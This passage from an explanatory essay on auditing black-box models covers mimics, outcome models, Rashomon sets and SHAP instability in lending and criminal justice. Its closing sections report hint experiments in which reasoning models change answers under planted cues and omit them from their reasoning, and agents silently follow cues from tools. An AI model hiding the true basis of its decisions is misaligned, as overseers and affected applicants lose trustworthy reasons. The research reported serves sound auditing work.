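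The auditor first checks how the score relates to outcomes, because the two may be on different scales. The Chicago police, for example, had a risk score that ran from 0 to 500, but the rate of shootings hardly changed for scores below 350 and then rose steeply. The auditor stretches or compresses such a score until it rises in a straight line with the log-odds of the outcome. This step, called calibration, keeps a difference in scale from looking like a difference in how the models treat people.

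Calibration also hides whether a model is too harsh on everyone, because it makes the scores match real-world outcomes on average. The comparison can still show that the model is too harsh on people with old cars relative to others.

Next, the auditor trains the mimic to make this quantity as small as possible:

Mimic error = average of (S − Ŝ)²

Here S is the deployed model's calibrated score for a case and Ŝ is the mimic's estimate of it. The auditor then trains the outcome model on the same cases and inputs, but with the real-world outcome as the target.

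Both models must have the same form. Tan and colleagues use an additive model like the one described for the car loan, with extra terms for pairs of inputs:

g(prediction) = h₀ + sum of hᵢ(xᵢ) + sum of hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The function g puts the prediction on a suitable scale, such as log-odds. Each hᵢ is a curve for one input, and each hᵢⱼ is the joint effect of two inputs. The auditor can subtract one model's curve for an input from the other's. Decision trees would be harder to compare, since one might split first on late payments and the other on the age of the car.

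Suppose that a fourteen-year-old car adds 0.9 to the log-odds in the mimic and 0.4 in the outcome model. The gap is 0.5, which suggests that the deployed model assigns more risk to old cars than borrowers' records support. To see whether this could be chance, the auditor trains both models many times on different parts of the data and calculates a 95% confidence interval:

gap ± 1.96 × standard error of the gap

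With a standard error of 0.1, the interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.7, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With a standard error of 0.3, it runs from about −0.1 to 1.1, which includes zero, so there may be no gap. Each interval applies to one value of one input, so an auditor who scans entire curves for gaps should expect to find a few by chance.

The last step tests whether the data lack an important input. Suppose the auditor's data leave out the age of the car. The mimic will then underestimate the bank's scores for people with old cars. If these people also default more often, the outcome model will underestimate their risk too. When the two models make their largest errors on the same people, the auditor should suspect that an input is missing.

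This test can find only inputs that help predict outcomes. Suppose the bank's model penalised people for their choice of email provider, and that choice had nothing to do with repayment. The mimic would make errors because of it, but the outcome model would not. The two models' errors would therefore be unrelated, so the test would miss the input.

### What the comparison found

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on two scores they already partly understood. One was a formula from other researchers for estimating whether a person stopped by New York police had a weapon. It gave 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. The mimic, trained on 126,457 scored cases with 40 inputs, recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave the other inputs zero. This was an easy test because the formula was itself additive.

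The Chicago police score estimated a person's chance of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The police had released 16 inputs and said that the score used eight of them. The mimic received all 16 but gave weight only to those eight, and none to the others, which included race and sex. The outcome model did give weight to the other eight, since they helped predict shootings. An auditor with only the outcome model could have wrongly concluded that the police score relied on them.

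Tan and colleagues give the mimic protected characteristics such as race, even if the deployed model never received them. A model that doesn't use race can still treat racial groups differently, because income or education may be correlated with race. If the mimic gives weight to race, the scores differ by race in a way that the other available inputs don't account for, but this doesn't prove that race was an input to the deployed model.

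For COMPAS, whose workings are secret, the comparison gave these results:

| Input | COMPAS compared with real-world outcomes |
|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | About the same effect on risk |
| Age | Similar from 20 to 70, lower risk at 18 and 19, different above 70 |
| Race | Higher risk for African Americans than outcomes suggested, lower for white people |
| Gender | Higher risk for women than outcomes suggested, lower for men |

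Past discrimination may bias the records of real-world outcomes. If the records overstate how often African Americans reoffend, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

Tan and colleagues say that they cannot tell what caused any particular gap without more tests. They give several possible explanations:

- There may be too few cases to train an accurate model. Only 3% of the people in the data were between 18 and 20, 0.5% were over 70, and 19% were women.
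- COMPAS may be too simple. Very young age interacted strongly with gender, the charge and length of stay. If COMPAS can't represent such combinations, it may need to give very young people a lower score overall.
- The developers may have deliberately kept the score simple at extreme ages, where outcomes vary a lot.
- COMPAS may use inputs that ProPublica did not have.

The evidence for missing inputs was fairly strong. The errors of the mimic and the outcome model had a correlation of about 0.10 to 0.13, compared with zero or close to it for the other scores. The mimic was also a poor copy, with a typical error of two points on a ten-point scale. More flexible models did no better. Adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, so a shortage of cases was probably not the main problem.

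This weakens the findings on race and gender. Suppose COMPAS used a question about employment that was not in the data, and the answers differed by race. Part of the effect of employment might then appear in the mimic as an effect of race. The gap would still be worth investigating, but the auditor could not say what had produced it.

Tan and colleagues also examined loans from the online lender Lending Club, using those from 2007 to 2011 that had reached the end of their terms. Having a mortgage increased the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the US housing crisis, than in later years. The effect was much smaller in the lender's own ratings, possibly because the lender was slow to update its model as conditions changed.

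### Newer mimic models

An examiner who can run the deployed model can now get a much better mimic of it. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to audit 32 models that predicted death or disability after a stroke. GPT-6 Astra could submit invented patients and see the predicted risk, but could not look inside the models. It then wrote a mimic of each one. On average, these mimics accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the original models' scores, compared with 95.9% for simpler mimics built by a human analyst.

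The better mimics were also longer, with a median of 128 terms compared with the analyst's 42. A reader can recalculate a formula with 128 terms but can't take it in at a glance. A bank that shortened it to four reasons for a letter would have to test those reasons separately, because the 97.6% applies only to the full formula.

Liu and Yang planted a flaw in 24 of the models, such as reversing the effect of a known risk factor. GPT-6 Astra audited each of these models three times and found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three misses were on the model with the smallest reversal. A script written to detect the flaws found all 24. The instructions to GPT-6 Astra named the three kinds of problem to look for, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have noticed an unexpected kind.

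Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the reported problems against the models, and 60% were false alarms. Most of the false alarms described something that the model did, but the effect was small. About 15% of the checked reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. An examiner should therefore treat each reported problem as a suggestion and rerun the deployed model to test it.

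Building a mimic can also take many queries, which adds to the cost if another company owns the deployed model and charges for them. In *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), a mimic of a text classifier needed roughly 500 to 750 queries before it gave a similar estimate of how unequally the classifier performed across groups.

Mimics can test the reasons a language model gives for its own choices. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had several small language models choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and the model had to name the attribute that mattered most. Freedman and Toni then fitted a simple mimic to each model's choices. An attribute's contribution was its weight in the mimic times the difference between the two options' ratings on that attribute.

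Suppose the mimic's weights are 1 for efficacy and 1.5 for safety. Drug A is two levels better on efficacy, which counts 2 in its favour, and one level worse on safety, which counts 1.5 against it. The mimic predicts that the language model will choose drug A because of efficacy. If the language model chooses drug A but its explanation lists safety as the most important factor, the explanation conflicts with the mimic's prediction.

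The mimics predicted 80% of new choices correctly, but the attribute that the language model named matched the mimic's main attribute in only 61% of cases. Some mismatches occur because the mimic predicted the wrong choice, so its main attribute supports the option that the language model rejected. Even a mimic that predicts the right choice may rely on different attributes than the language model did. A mismatch is therefore evidence against the stated reason but does not prove it false.

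Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, test an explanation more directly by turning it into a challenger. They add up curves that describe the effect of each input and see how well the total predicts the deployed model's scores for new cases. They fit only the overall level to the scores.

Suppose a bank's charts show an old car adding 2 points to the risk, when the model adds 8. An ordinary mimic would learn the correct 8 from the model's scores, so it wouldn't reveal the mistake in the charts. A challenger built from the charts would add only 2, so its scores for people with old cars would differ from the model's. However, its scores can also differ because two inputs have a joint effect that separate curves can't show. It also tests only charts of the model's overall behaviour, not the reasons in one applicant's letter.

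Selbæk and Hammer tested this on 13 real datasets and 9 artificial designs. Curves built from SHAP values did best on the real data, where inputs tend to be correlated. When inputs were independent, simpler charts of average effects did slightly better. Selbæk and Hammer also deliberately damaged some explanations to test which established measures could detect the damage. Infidelity, the squared gap between predicted and actual changes in the score, failed to detect scrambled explanations.

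Auditors without access to a system often explain a mimic and present the result as an explanation of the original. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) shows that critics can contest such an explanation by choosing a different mimic. The paper's method learns how well each input predicts the system's output when some of the other inputs are hidden. This is arguably still a mimic, since it fits a transparent model to the system's outputs, but it measures something different from SHAP.

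Rawal and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that gave a 30-year-old patient a 23.5% chance of diabetes. Their method, Rule of Thumb, showed age lowering the prediction, while SHAP showed age raising it. Both can be correct, because Rule of Thumb measures what an observer can infer about the likely output from the patient's age, whereas SHAP measures how the output changes when the age changes.

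Rule of Thumb can also give weight to information that the system never received, which could help an auditor find out whether refusals are linked to race. But a refusal letter has to name factors that the lender considered or scored, and a factor can predict refusals even if the lender never used it.

### When the model disagrees with real-world outcomes

Suppose an old car adds 8 points to the risk score in the bank's model, and a close mimic confirms this. In an outcome model, trained on borrowers' repayment records, it adds only 3. The bank's model may overstate the risk of lending to people with old cars. But a letter that cited "age of automobile" would still be faithful, because the car's age raised the score.

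A letter can also be unfaithful when there is no gap. The possibilities are:

| | Outcome model adds 3 points for an old car | Outcome model adds 8 points for an old car |
|---|---|---|
| Letter names the car | Faithful letter, possible fault in the model | Faithful letter, no sign of a fault |
| Letter leaves out the car | Unfaithful letter, possible fault in the model | Unfaithful letter, no sign of a fault |

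An examiner who compares the letter directly with the outcome model can therefore reach the wrong conclusion. If late payments are the strongest predictor of default, a letter that cites late payments will match the outcome model, even though the deployed model refused the applicant because of her car. The examiner needs a mimic or a replay to find out what the deployed model did.

The gap is only a possible fault, partly because banks don't know whether the people they refused would have repaid. This bank therefore has few repayment records for people like the applicant, and its outcome model learns mostly from accepted borrowers. If staff accepted some people with old cars because of information missing from the records, such as a large deposit, the outcome model will make old cars look safer than they are.

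A challenger trained to mimic the deployed model can't show whether that model is right, because a good mimic copies its mistakes. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (Pan, Meng and Suk, 2026) describes a small language model trained to reproduce another model's estimates and explain them in words. In simulations, it learned correct estimates almost perfectly. When it was trained on a realistic model's estimates, nearly all of its error came from that model, and it repeated those errors in confident, fluent prose.

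Pan and colleagues then applied the method to real data on how advanced maths courses affect college enrolment. They checked each explanation against the attributions it was supposed to describe, and 98.8% passed. This shows that the language model described the attributions accurately, but not that the estimates behind them were right.

### When the model is accurate and the explanation is faithful

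Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that an accurate model and a faithful explanation of it do not establish what causes the outcome it predicts. They are writing about science, where researchers often explain a model in the hope of learning about nature, but their argument applies equally to borrowers. Even if the bank's model predicts defaults accurately and a faithful explanation attributes its scores to the age of the car, it does not follow that old cars cause people to default.

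Reliability tests compare a model's predictions with real-world outcomes, and faithfulness tests compare an explanation with the model. Neither compares how the model reaches its predictions with how the outcomes come about, so better results on both tests do not show whether those two processes match.

Oh and Jin's first example is a set of neural networks that detected a viral infection in chest X-rays. The networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the body, because the positive and negative images came from different sources. Saliency maps showed this faithfully, and swapping the markers confirmed it. The networks lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals. The maps had highlighted the markers in the same way as signs of disease, so someone had to know about X-rays to see the problem.

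Further testing will not always reveal such a shortcut. Suppose sick patients lie differently from healthy ones in every hospital that researchers can study. A model that detects disease and a model that detects posture would make identical predictions in every test. To tell them apart, researchers would have to deliberately test a sick patient lying the way healthy patients do, and they would need to suspect already that posture mattered.

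Oh and Jin go further and imagine a model that is right in every possible case and uses no shortcuts. It could still compute its answers by a different process from the one in nature, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku got the right answer to 36 plus 59 without using the method taught in schools. A faithful explanation would describe the model's process, and a scientist who took that for nature's process would be right only by luck.

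One reply is that developers can build known causes into a model, so that it has to work as the world does. Oh and Jin accept that explanations of such a model may describe the world correctly. But those explanations only return what the developers assumed when they built the model.

A bank can still rely on accurate predictions. Oh and Jin also accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses, provided that researchers have other evidence or can test them. Liu and Yang's experiment suggests that such hypotheses often fail. GPT-6 Astra found 601 unexpected relationships in the eight stroke models without planted flaws, but only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for randomly chosen pairs of inputs.

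An initial check against the original training data removed many of the bad relationships. Of those that passed, 33% held in later patients, about the same as the 30% for relationships found by an ordinary statistical search. Because GPT-6 Astra's mimics were highly faithful, much of what they described was probably noise that the models had learned.

The bank can truthfully tell the car loan applicant that a newer car would have lowered her score, but it has no evidence that buying one would make her more likely to repay. A newer car would probably cost more, and the larger repayments could make her more likely to default.

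## Why agreement between models does not prove an explanation

Agreement between a bank's deployed model and a readable mimic does not prove that the bank's refusal letters are faithful. Suppose the deployed model is a neural network, and the bank trains a mimic that gives almost the same scores. A letter gives late payments as the main reason for a refusal, and late payments also get the most points in the mimic's curves. The bank concludes from this that the letter is right.

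Its argument has three premises:

1. The challenger's outputs match the deployed model's.
2. People can read the challenger's reasons.
3. The explanation of the deployed model gives the same reasons.

The conclusion follows only if two models with the same outputs must also produce them in the same way. The bank hasn't shown this, and it is often false.

### Two inputs that are always equal

Suppose the bank has two counts of each applicant's late payments, a from its own records and b from a credit bureau, and the two are equal in every past application. One model calculates its score as 2a, another as 2b and a third as a + b. All three give 6 points to an applicant with three late payments, and they agree on everyone else in the data.

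Their attributions differ. For a model that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give a simple formula for the Shapley values:

φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

Here βᵢ is the weight of an input, xᵢ is the applicant's value and μᵢ is the average value. If the average borrower has one late payment, the results are:

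| Model | Score when a = 3 and b = 3 | Attribution to a | Attribution to b | Score when a = 3 and b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 2b | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| a + b | 6 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose the bank has deployed 2b, uses 2a as the challenger, and sends a letter citing the late payments in its own records. All three premises are true. The scores match perfectly, anyone can read the challenger, and the letter gives the challenger's reason. But the letter is wrong, because the deployed model used only the bureau's count.

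The last column shows how to tell the models apart. The examiner changes b to 0 in one application, leaves a at 3, and runs the deployed model. The score will be 6, 0 or 3, depending on which of the three models is deployed.

The difference matters when one of the counts is wrong. If the bureau confuses an applicant with someone else, she might have a = 0 and b = 3. The deployed model would give her 6 points and the challenger would give her none. A letter that cited the bank's own records would lead her to check the wrong file.

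Some explanation tools would not show the difference between the models. The formula above is for interventional Shapley values, which treat each input as if it could vary independently. Observational Shapley values also account for how the inputs are related in the data. Since b = 3 always means a = 3 in the data, this version gives b half the credit even in the model 2a, which never uses b. All three models then get attributions of 2 and 2. Chen and colleagues found the same effect in a model that predicted deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Observational values gave some credit to body mass index, which was not an input.

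The bank's argument would be much stronger if the challenger matched the deployed model on every possible combination of inputs. Both models would then respond identically to any change in the inputs, so any explanation of how the output depends on the inputs would be true of both or neither. They could still compute the output in different ways, like the two methods of adding 36 and 59. No bank can test every combination, but a match on a few hundred deliberately varied applications may be better evidence than a match on a million ordinary ones.

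### Many models that predict equally well

Inputs in real data are rarely identical, but they often share enough information for very different models to predict equally well. Breiman (2001) called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses agree on the facts of an incident but tell different stories about it.

Breiman imagines a statistician who wants to predict something from the best five of 30 inputs. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five, and many of the resulting equations usually have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman sketches three such equations, which use almost entirely different inputs. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same error. Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that statisticians can't determine which model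 generated the data because of this effect.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned this idea into a measurement. They choose a class of models, a reference model and a small tolerance ε. The Rashomon set is every model f in the class for which

loss(f) ≤ loss(reference) + ε

where loss is the average prediction error. They then measure how much each model relies on an input by scrambling that input's values among the people in the data:

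reliance = loss with the input scrambled ÷ loss with the original data

A reliance of 1 means that scrambling doesn't change the error, and 2 means that scrambling doubles it. The lowest and highest values in the Rashomon set form a range, which Fisher and colleagues call model class reliance.

Suppose a bank finds that reliance on the age of the car runs from 1 to 1.6 across the good models in a class. Some of those models do not use the car's age, so the bank cannot tell from a model's accuracy whether it uses the age. If the range ran from 1.3 to 1.6, every good model in the class would rely on the car's age to some extent. The bank could then infer from accuracy alone that its own model did too, provided that the model belonged to that class.

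Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, the secret reoffending score that Tan and colleagues also studied. They measured how much reliance on race and sex there was among models that predicted the COMPAS score fairly well, and concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one good model in the class relied on race and sex as much as COMPAS did. That is a weaker assumption than COMPAS itself being in the class, but it is still hard to verify for a secret model, particularly one that seems to use inputs missing from the data. An input can also influence many scores without being dominant.

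### How much the explanations differ

The largest recent comparison, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), covers 24 datasets, including credit, health and criminal justice. It uses four kinds of model built from many decision trees, plus a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. The study compared SHAP attributions between pairs of models, using only cases where all five models made the same prediction. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the attributions ranked the inputs very differently, with a rank correlation below 0.5.

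The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models, but 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. For defendants in the COMPAS data whom both types of model rated high-risk, a tree-based model gave the most weight to prior convictions, while the logistic regression gave the most to age. A court that saw only one of these explanations would not know that changing the model would change the main reason.

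These figures probably overstate the problem for a close mimic. The models only had to make the same yes-or-no prediction, so one could estimate the risk at 51% and another at 99%. The logistic regression was also about three percentage points less accurate than the others, and the study used a different version of SHAP for it. In a further experiment, two XGBoost models trained with different random seeds agreed perfectly, but they were probably identical because XGBoost training involves no randomness at its default settings.

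Models of the same type can also differ. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 100 neural networks that differed only in their random choices during training. Two networks could put a case in the same class but rank different inputs highest. On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally caused more disagreement than changing the order of the training examples, and it also tended to leave fewer networks close to the best accuracy. Models in a small Rashomon set, the group close to the best accuracy, may therefore still rank inputs differently. The data covered spoken letters, handwritten digits and artificial waveforms, so the amount of disagreement could be different for loans.

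In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked whether an open language model could stand in for a closed one. They gave 11 models yes-or-no questions about short passages, then deleted one sentence at a time and measured how each model's answer shifted. They compared pairs of models by squared correlation, where 1 is a perfect match. The median was 0.72 for the answers, but only 0.45 for the effects of deleting sentences and 0.17 for the effects of deleting single words.

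Much of the agreement on answers came from both models being right, so these results are weaker evidence than they seem that models agree on answers more than on reasons. Among questions whose correct answer was yes, agreement was 0.50 for confidence and 0.43 for influential sentences. Among those that both models answered correctly, the figures were 0.21 and 0.56, so the models agreed more about which sentences were influential than about how confident to be. Two credit models that predict default well will also tend to give similar scores because both are often right. A bank should therefore check whether their scores still match among people who all defaulted, or who all repaid.

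The third premise also has a problem, because an explanation tool may give different reasons when it is run again on the same case. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP repeatedly on the same models and cases. For one loan refusal, the first run gave the amount of credit, existing credit lines and length of the loan as the top three factors. The second run compared the applicant with a different random sample of people and gave savings, the state of the current account and credit history instead.

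With the same type of neural network on a larger credit dataset, the top factor differed in 43% of pairs of runs. It was far more stable on the smaller dataset that the refusal came from, where the usual top factor came first in about 96% of runs. A bank can make the third premise true by rerunning the tool until it matches the challenger.

### When a challenger disagrees

It is just as wrong to reject an explanation because a challenger gives different reasons. Suppose the bank using model 2b sends a letter citing the bureau's count. The letter is faithful, but an examiner who compares it with challenger 2a will find a conflict and may order a change that would make the letter wrong.

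An outcome model makes this mistake more likely because it describes the borrowers, not the bank's model. It can give weight to inputs that the deployed model never used, as one did in Tan and colleagues' study of the Chicago police score.

A disagreement is still a reason to investigate. It may come from an unfaithful explanation, a difference between the models or random variation in the tool. The examiner can check for random variation by rerunning the tool on the deployed model, then alter the disputed inputs to find out which reasons hold.

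### What average fidelity can hide

A challenger may match the deployed model very well on average and badly for the person who has complained. Suppose a bank compares its model's decisions on 1,000 applicants with a mimic's:

| Applicants | Number | Same decision from both models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a domestic credit history | 950 | 945 | 99.5% |
| Recent immigrants without one | 50 | 25 | 50% |
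| Everyone | 1,000 | 970 | 97% |

The bank could truthfully report a fidelity of 97%. But for recent immigrants, the mimic predicts approval or refusal no better than a coin toss, so it can't be used to explain the bank's decisions about them.

Average fidelity also depends on who applies. If the bank opens a branch where 40% of applicants have no domestic credit history, fidelity there will be about 80%, although neither model has changed. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) makes the same point about mimics that copy a model only near one case. It recommends reporting average fidelity and also checking whether the mimic matches the model on the case itself and on any group of cases that matters for the explanation's purpose.

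These failures may be concentrated among the people who most need an explanation. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites research by Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, who found that equally good models disagree most near the decision threshold, and that these disagreements disproportionately affect minority groups. Average fidelity includes many cases far from the threshold, where almost any sensible mimic would reach the same decision.

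A mimic can also miss what makes the deployed model worth using. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found simple mimics that matched a neural network closely but did not reproduce its advantage over simpler models. In several cases, the mimic predicted real-world outcomes less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data. If a bank chose a neural network because it handles unusual borrowers better, a mimic like this could miss that behaviour.

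Dividing the results into groups helps only if the bank's data include the relevant cases. Model 2a matches 2b perfectly in every group because the two counts of late payments never differ in the data. The bank sees the mismatch only when it tests an application in which the counts differ.

### Using many challengers

One reply is to compare the explanation with many challengers instead of one. Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score for each case, the average rank correlation between the attributions of every pair of models. A fifth model agreed with the other four 89% of the time when their score was above 0.7, but only 34% of the time when it was below 0.5.

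Comparing several challengers avoids relying on one arbitrary challenger, and a bank can use it to judge whether its choice of model is likely to affect the reasons. But it doesn't test the deployed model. Suppose ten challengers all refuse an applicant because of late payments, while the deployed model refuses her because of her postcode. The challengers' reliability score will be high because they agree, but a letter citing late payments as the reason will still be false.

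Thackshanaramana advises against giving any single model's explanation as the official reason when the score is low. This is poor advice for a lender, which has to explain the model it used even if another model would have relied on different factors, though it makes sense for a researcher studying why people default.

Challengers trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. Tan and colleagues argue that when their mimic and outcome model agree about an input, such as the number of prior offences, we can be more confident that the mimic is faithful to COMPAS. I think this is weak evidence, because they trained both models on the same people and used the same model form for both. If two inputs nearly always rise together, both models may split the effect between those inputs in the same way, however COMPAS uses them.

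Breiman suggested combining many competing models, which can make predictions more accurate and more stable. But an averaged explanation describes the combination, so it is faithful only if the bank uses the combination to make decisions. Apicella and colleagues recommend reporting how much the individual attributions vary alongside any average. Without that, an average of 2 points for each count could come from two models that both use a + b, or from one that uses 2a and another that uses 2b.

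### Reporting a range

The ranges that Fisher and colleagues proposed are less misleading than a single number because they show how much the answer depends on the choice of model. They are most useful when they are narrow. The range for either of the two counts of late payments starts at zero reliance, because a good model can use the other count instead.

Fisher and colleagues also describe a conditional version, which scrambles an input only among people who are alike on the other inputs. This measures the information that only that input provides and avoids testing impossible combinations, but it can't distinguish the three models in the example. People with the same b also have the same a, so scrambling a among them changes nothing, and even the model 2a appears not to rely on a.

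The range also depends on finding all the good models. According to *VAR* (2025), researchers can now list the complete Rashomon set for decision trees and additive models, but can only sample it for neural networks, so the true range for a neural network may be wider than the reported one. And because reliance is an average over many people, even a narrow range can't show why the bank refused a particular person.

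Hwang and colleagues recommend a different kind of range, found by running the explanation tool many times on one model. A bank would then know not to put a factor in a letter if it appears in only half the runs. But a tool can give stable results that are inaccurate. One way of choosing the comparison sample greatly reduced the variation between runs, yet often gave a different top three factors from a calculation that used all the training data.

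### Altering inputs on the deployed model

The most direct reply is to run the deployed model with altered inputs instead of inferring its reasons from other models. This test doesn't need the unstated premise in the bank's argument. If changing b lowers the score from 6 to 0, the model relied on b for that applicant, regardless of what any challenger does.

Chen and colleagues compared interventional and observational Shapley values using a logistic regression trained on Lending Club loans. They ranked each applicant's inputs by each version, then replaced up to ten of them with their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a logistic regression an input's interventional value is exactly the drop in log-odds from setting it to its average. It still shows why interventional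 values suit advice about a particular lender's model. An applicant who relied on observational values might change something that the model doesn't use.

Researchers disagree about whether such changes are a fair test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Janzing and colleagues recommend interventional values for almost every purpose, because using observational values confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues prefer observational values for risk management. They object that interventional values test the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, which can produce implausibly large attributions when inputs are highly correlated.

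For a refusal letter, Janzing and colleagues have the stronger argument, because the letter has to describe what the lender's model did. But the objection is a good reason to keep the altered applications realistic. Changing one input at a time can also miss a reason when either of two reasons was enough for a refusal.

The examiner could start by setting both counts of late payments to 0, which tests whether late payments mattered without creating an unusual record. Changing only the bureau's count then shows which source the model used. The two counts matched in every past application, but they could easily differ in a future one, because credit bureaus make mistakes. Testing a 20-year-old with a thirty-year credit history would be much less useful, because no such applicant could exist.

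## Language models that state their own reasons

The reasons tested so far came from the bank's staff or a separate tool, but a language model that assesses loan applications can write its own. It might return "refuse" with a fluent paragraph about late payments and a recent move, and the bank could copy that paragraph into its letter to the applicant.

The paragraph explaining the refusal is part of the model's output. Software records the other entries in a decision log, such as the inputs and the model version, regardless of what the model writes. If the bank also stores the paragraph, the log proves that the model wrote it on 3 March, but not that late payments led to the refusal.

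### Reasons written before and after the answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token can depend on all the text before it. Reasoning written before the answer, called a chain of thought, can therefore help produce it. If the model writes that debts of $900 a month are 36% of an income of $2,500, it can use the 36% in its decision.

An explanation that a model writes after its answer can't have caused that answer. It may still be correct, just as a loan officer can correctly explain yesterday's decision. But when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained, after answering, how it had added 36 and 59, its explanation was wrong.

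Reasoning written before the answer doesn't necessarily affect it either. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasoning as computation, where the model needs to write out the steps to reach its answer, from reasoning as rationalisation, where it justifies an answer it has already settled on. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a finding by Boppana and colleagues that models often continue reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

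### The hint experiment

The best-known test of a chain of thought plants an influence that the examiner knows about. For a loan model, it would work like this:

1. The examiner runs an application, and the model approves it.
2. The examiner adds a cue that shouldn't matter, such as "the branch manager expects a refusal", and runs the application again.
3. If the model now refuses, the examiner counts the case as influenced by the cue.
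4. The examiner checks whether the reasoning in the influenced case acknowledges the cue.

The result is a disclosure rate:

disclosure rate = influenced cases that acknowledge the cue ÷ all influenced cases

If the manager's opinion turns 40 approvals into refusals and the model's reasoning acknowledges that opinion in 10 of them, the acknowledgment rate is 25%. In the other 30 refusals, the stated reasons omit what changed the decision.

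Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. They biased multiple-choice questions, for example by attributing an answer to an expert. The models often followed the bias and gave explanations that never mentioned it.

Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, repeated the test on two reasoning models, using six kinds of cue. When a cue influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the cue tended to be longer, so length does not indicate honesty.

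Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each cue pointed to a wrong answer. The five cues that consisted of text influenced 10,276 answers, and the models disclosed the cue in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently more open. The type of cue also mattered:

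| What the cue told the model | Influenced answers | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata listed this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

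The models were least likely to disclose pressure to be consistent or to agree with an expert. This should concern lenders, because a loan file may well contain an earlier assessment or a senior colleague's opinion.

These rates depend heavily on how researchers count disclosures. Young's main judge, another language model, decided whether the reasoning relied on the cue. A second method accepted any matching phrase and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models. For the professor cue, the second method gave a disclosure rate of 97.3%, compared with 53.9% from the main judge. A model that writes "the professor suggests B, but I will work it out myself" and then argues for B has mentioned the cue while denying its influence.

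The wording of the cue can matter as well. DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice what Chen's team had found. Young suggests that more explicit cues, a broader definition of disclosure and possible changes to the model explain the difference.

Cues that point to wrong answers may also make models look more open than they usually are. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

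A bank that stores only the final reply may lose most of the disclosures. In a rough keyword search, Young found mentions of the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the cue appeared in 93% of the reasoning texts and none of the replies.

### Cues that arrive through other software

In most hint experiments, the cue is in the user's message. But an AI agent often gets information from other software, such as a tool that searches the bank's email. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) compares cues from these two sources on 15 open-weight models.

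The researchers asked the models for opinions on questions such as how a county should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each cue revealed one of the user's preferences, for instance that the user was conservative. Some cues stated the preference in a summary, while others left the model to infer it from raw material such as emails or browsing history. They then checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than looking for a mention of the preference.

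All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the same cue came from a tool instead of the user's message. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. To measure how often a model follows a cue silently, Gema and colleagues use:

silent following = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

If half of the answers follow the cue and the reasoning records that decision in 60% of them, the model silently follows the cue in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of cases. Silent following was 3 to 21 percentage points more common for cues from tools, depending on the model. An agent that found a colleague's email about cutting back on lending in one district might therefore refuse an applicant from there without mentioning the email.

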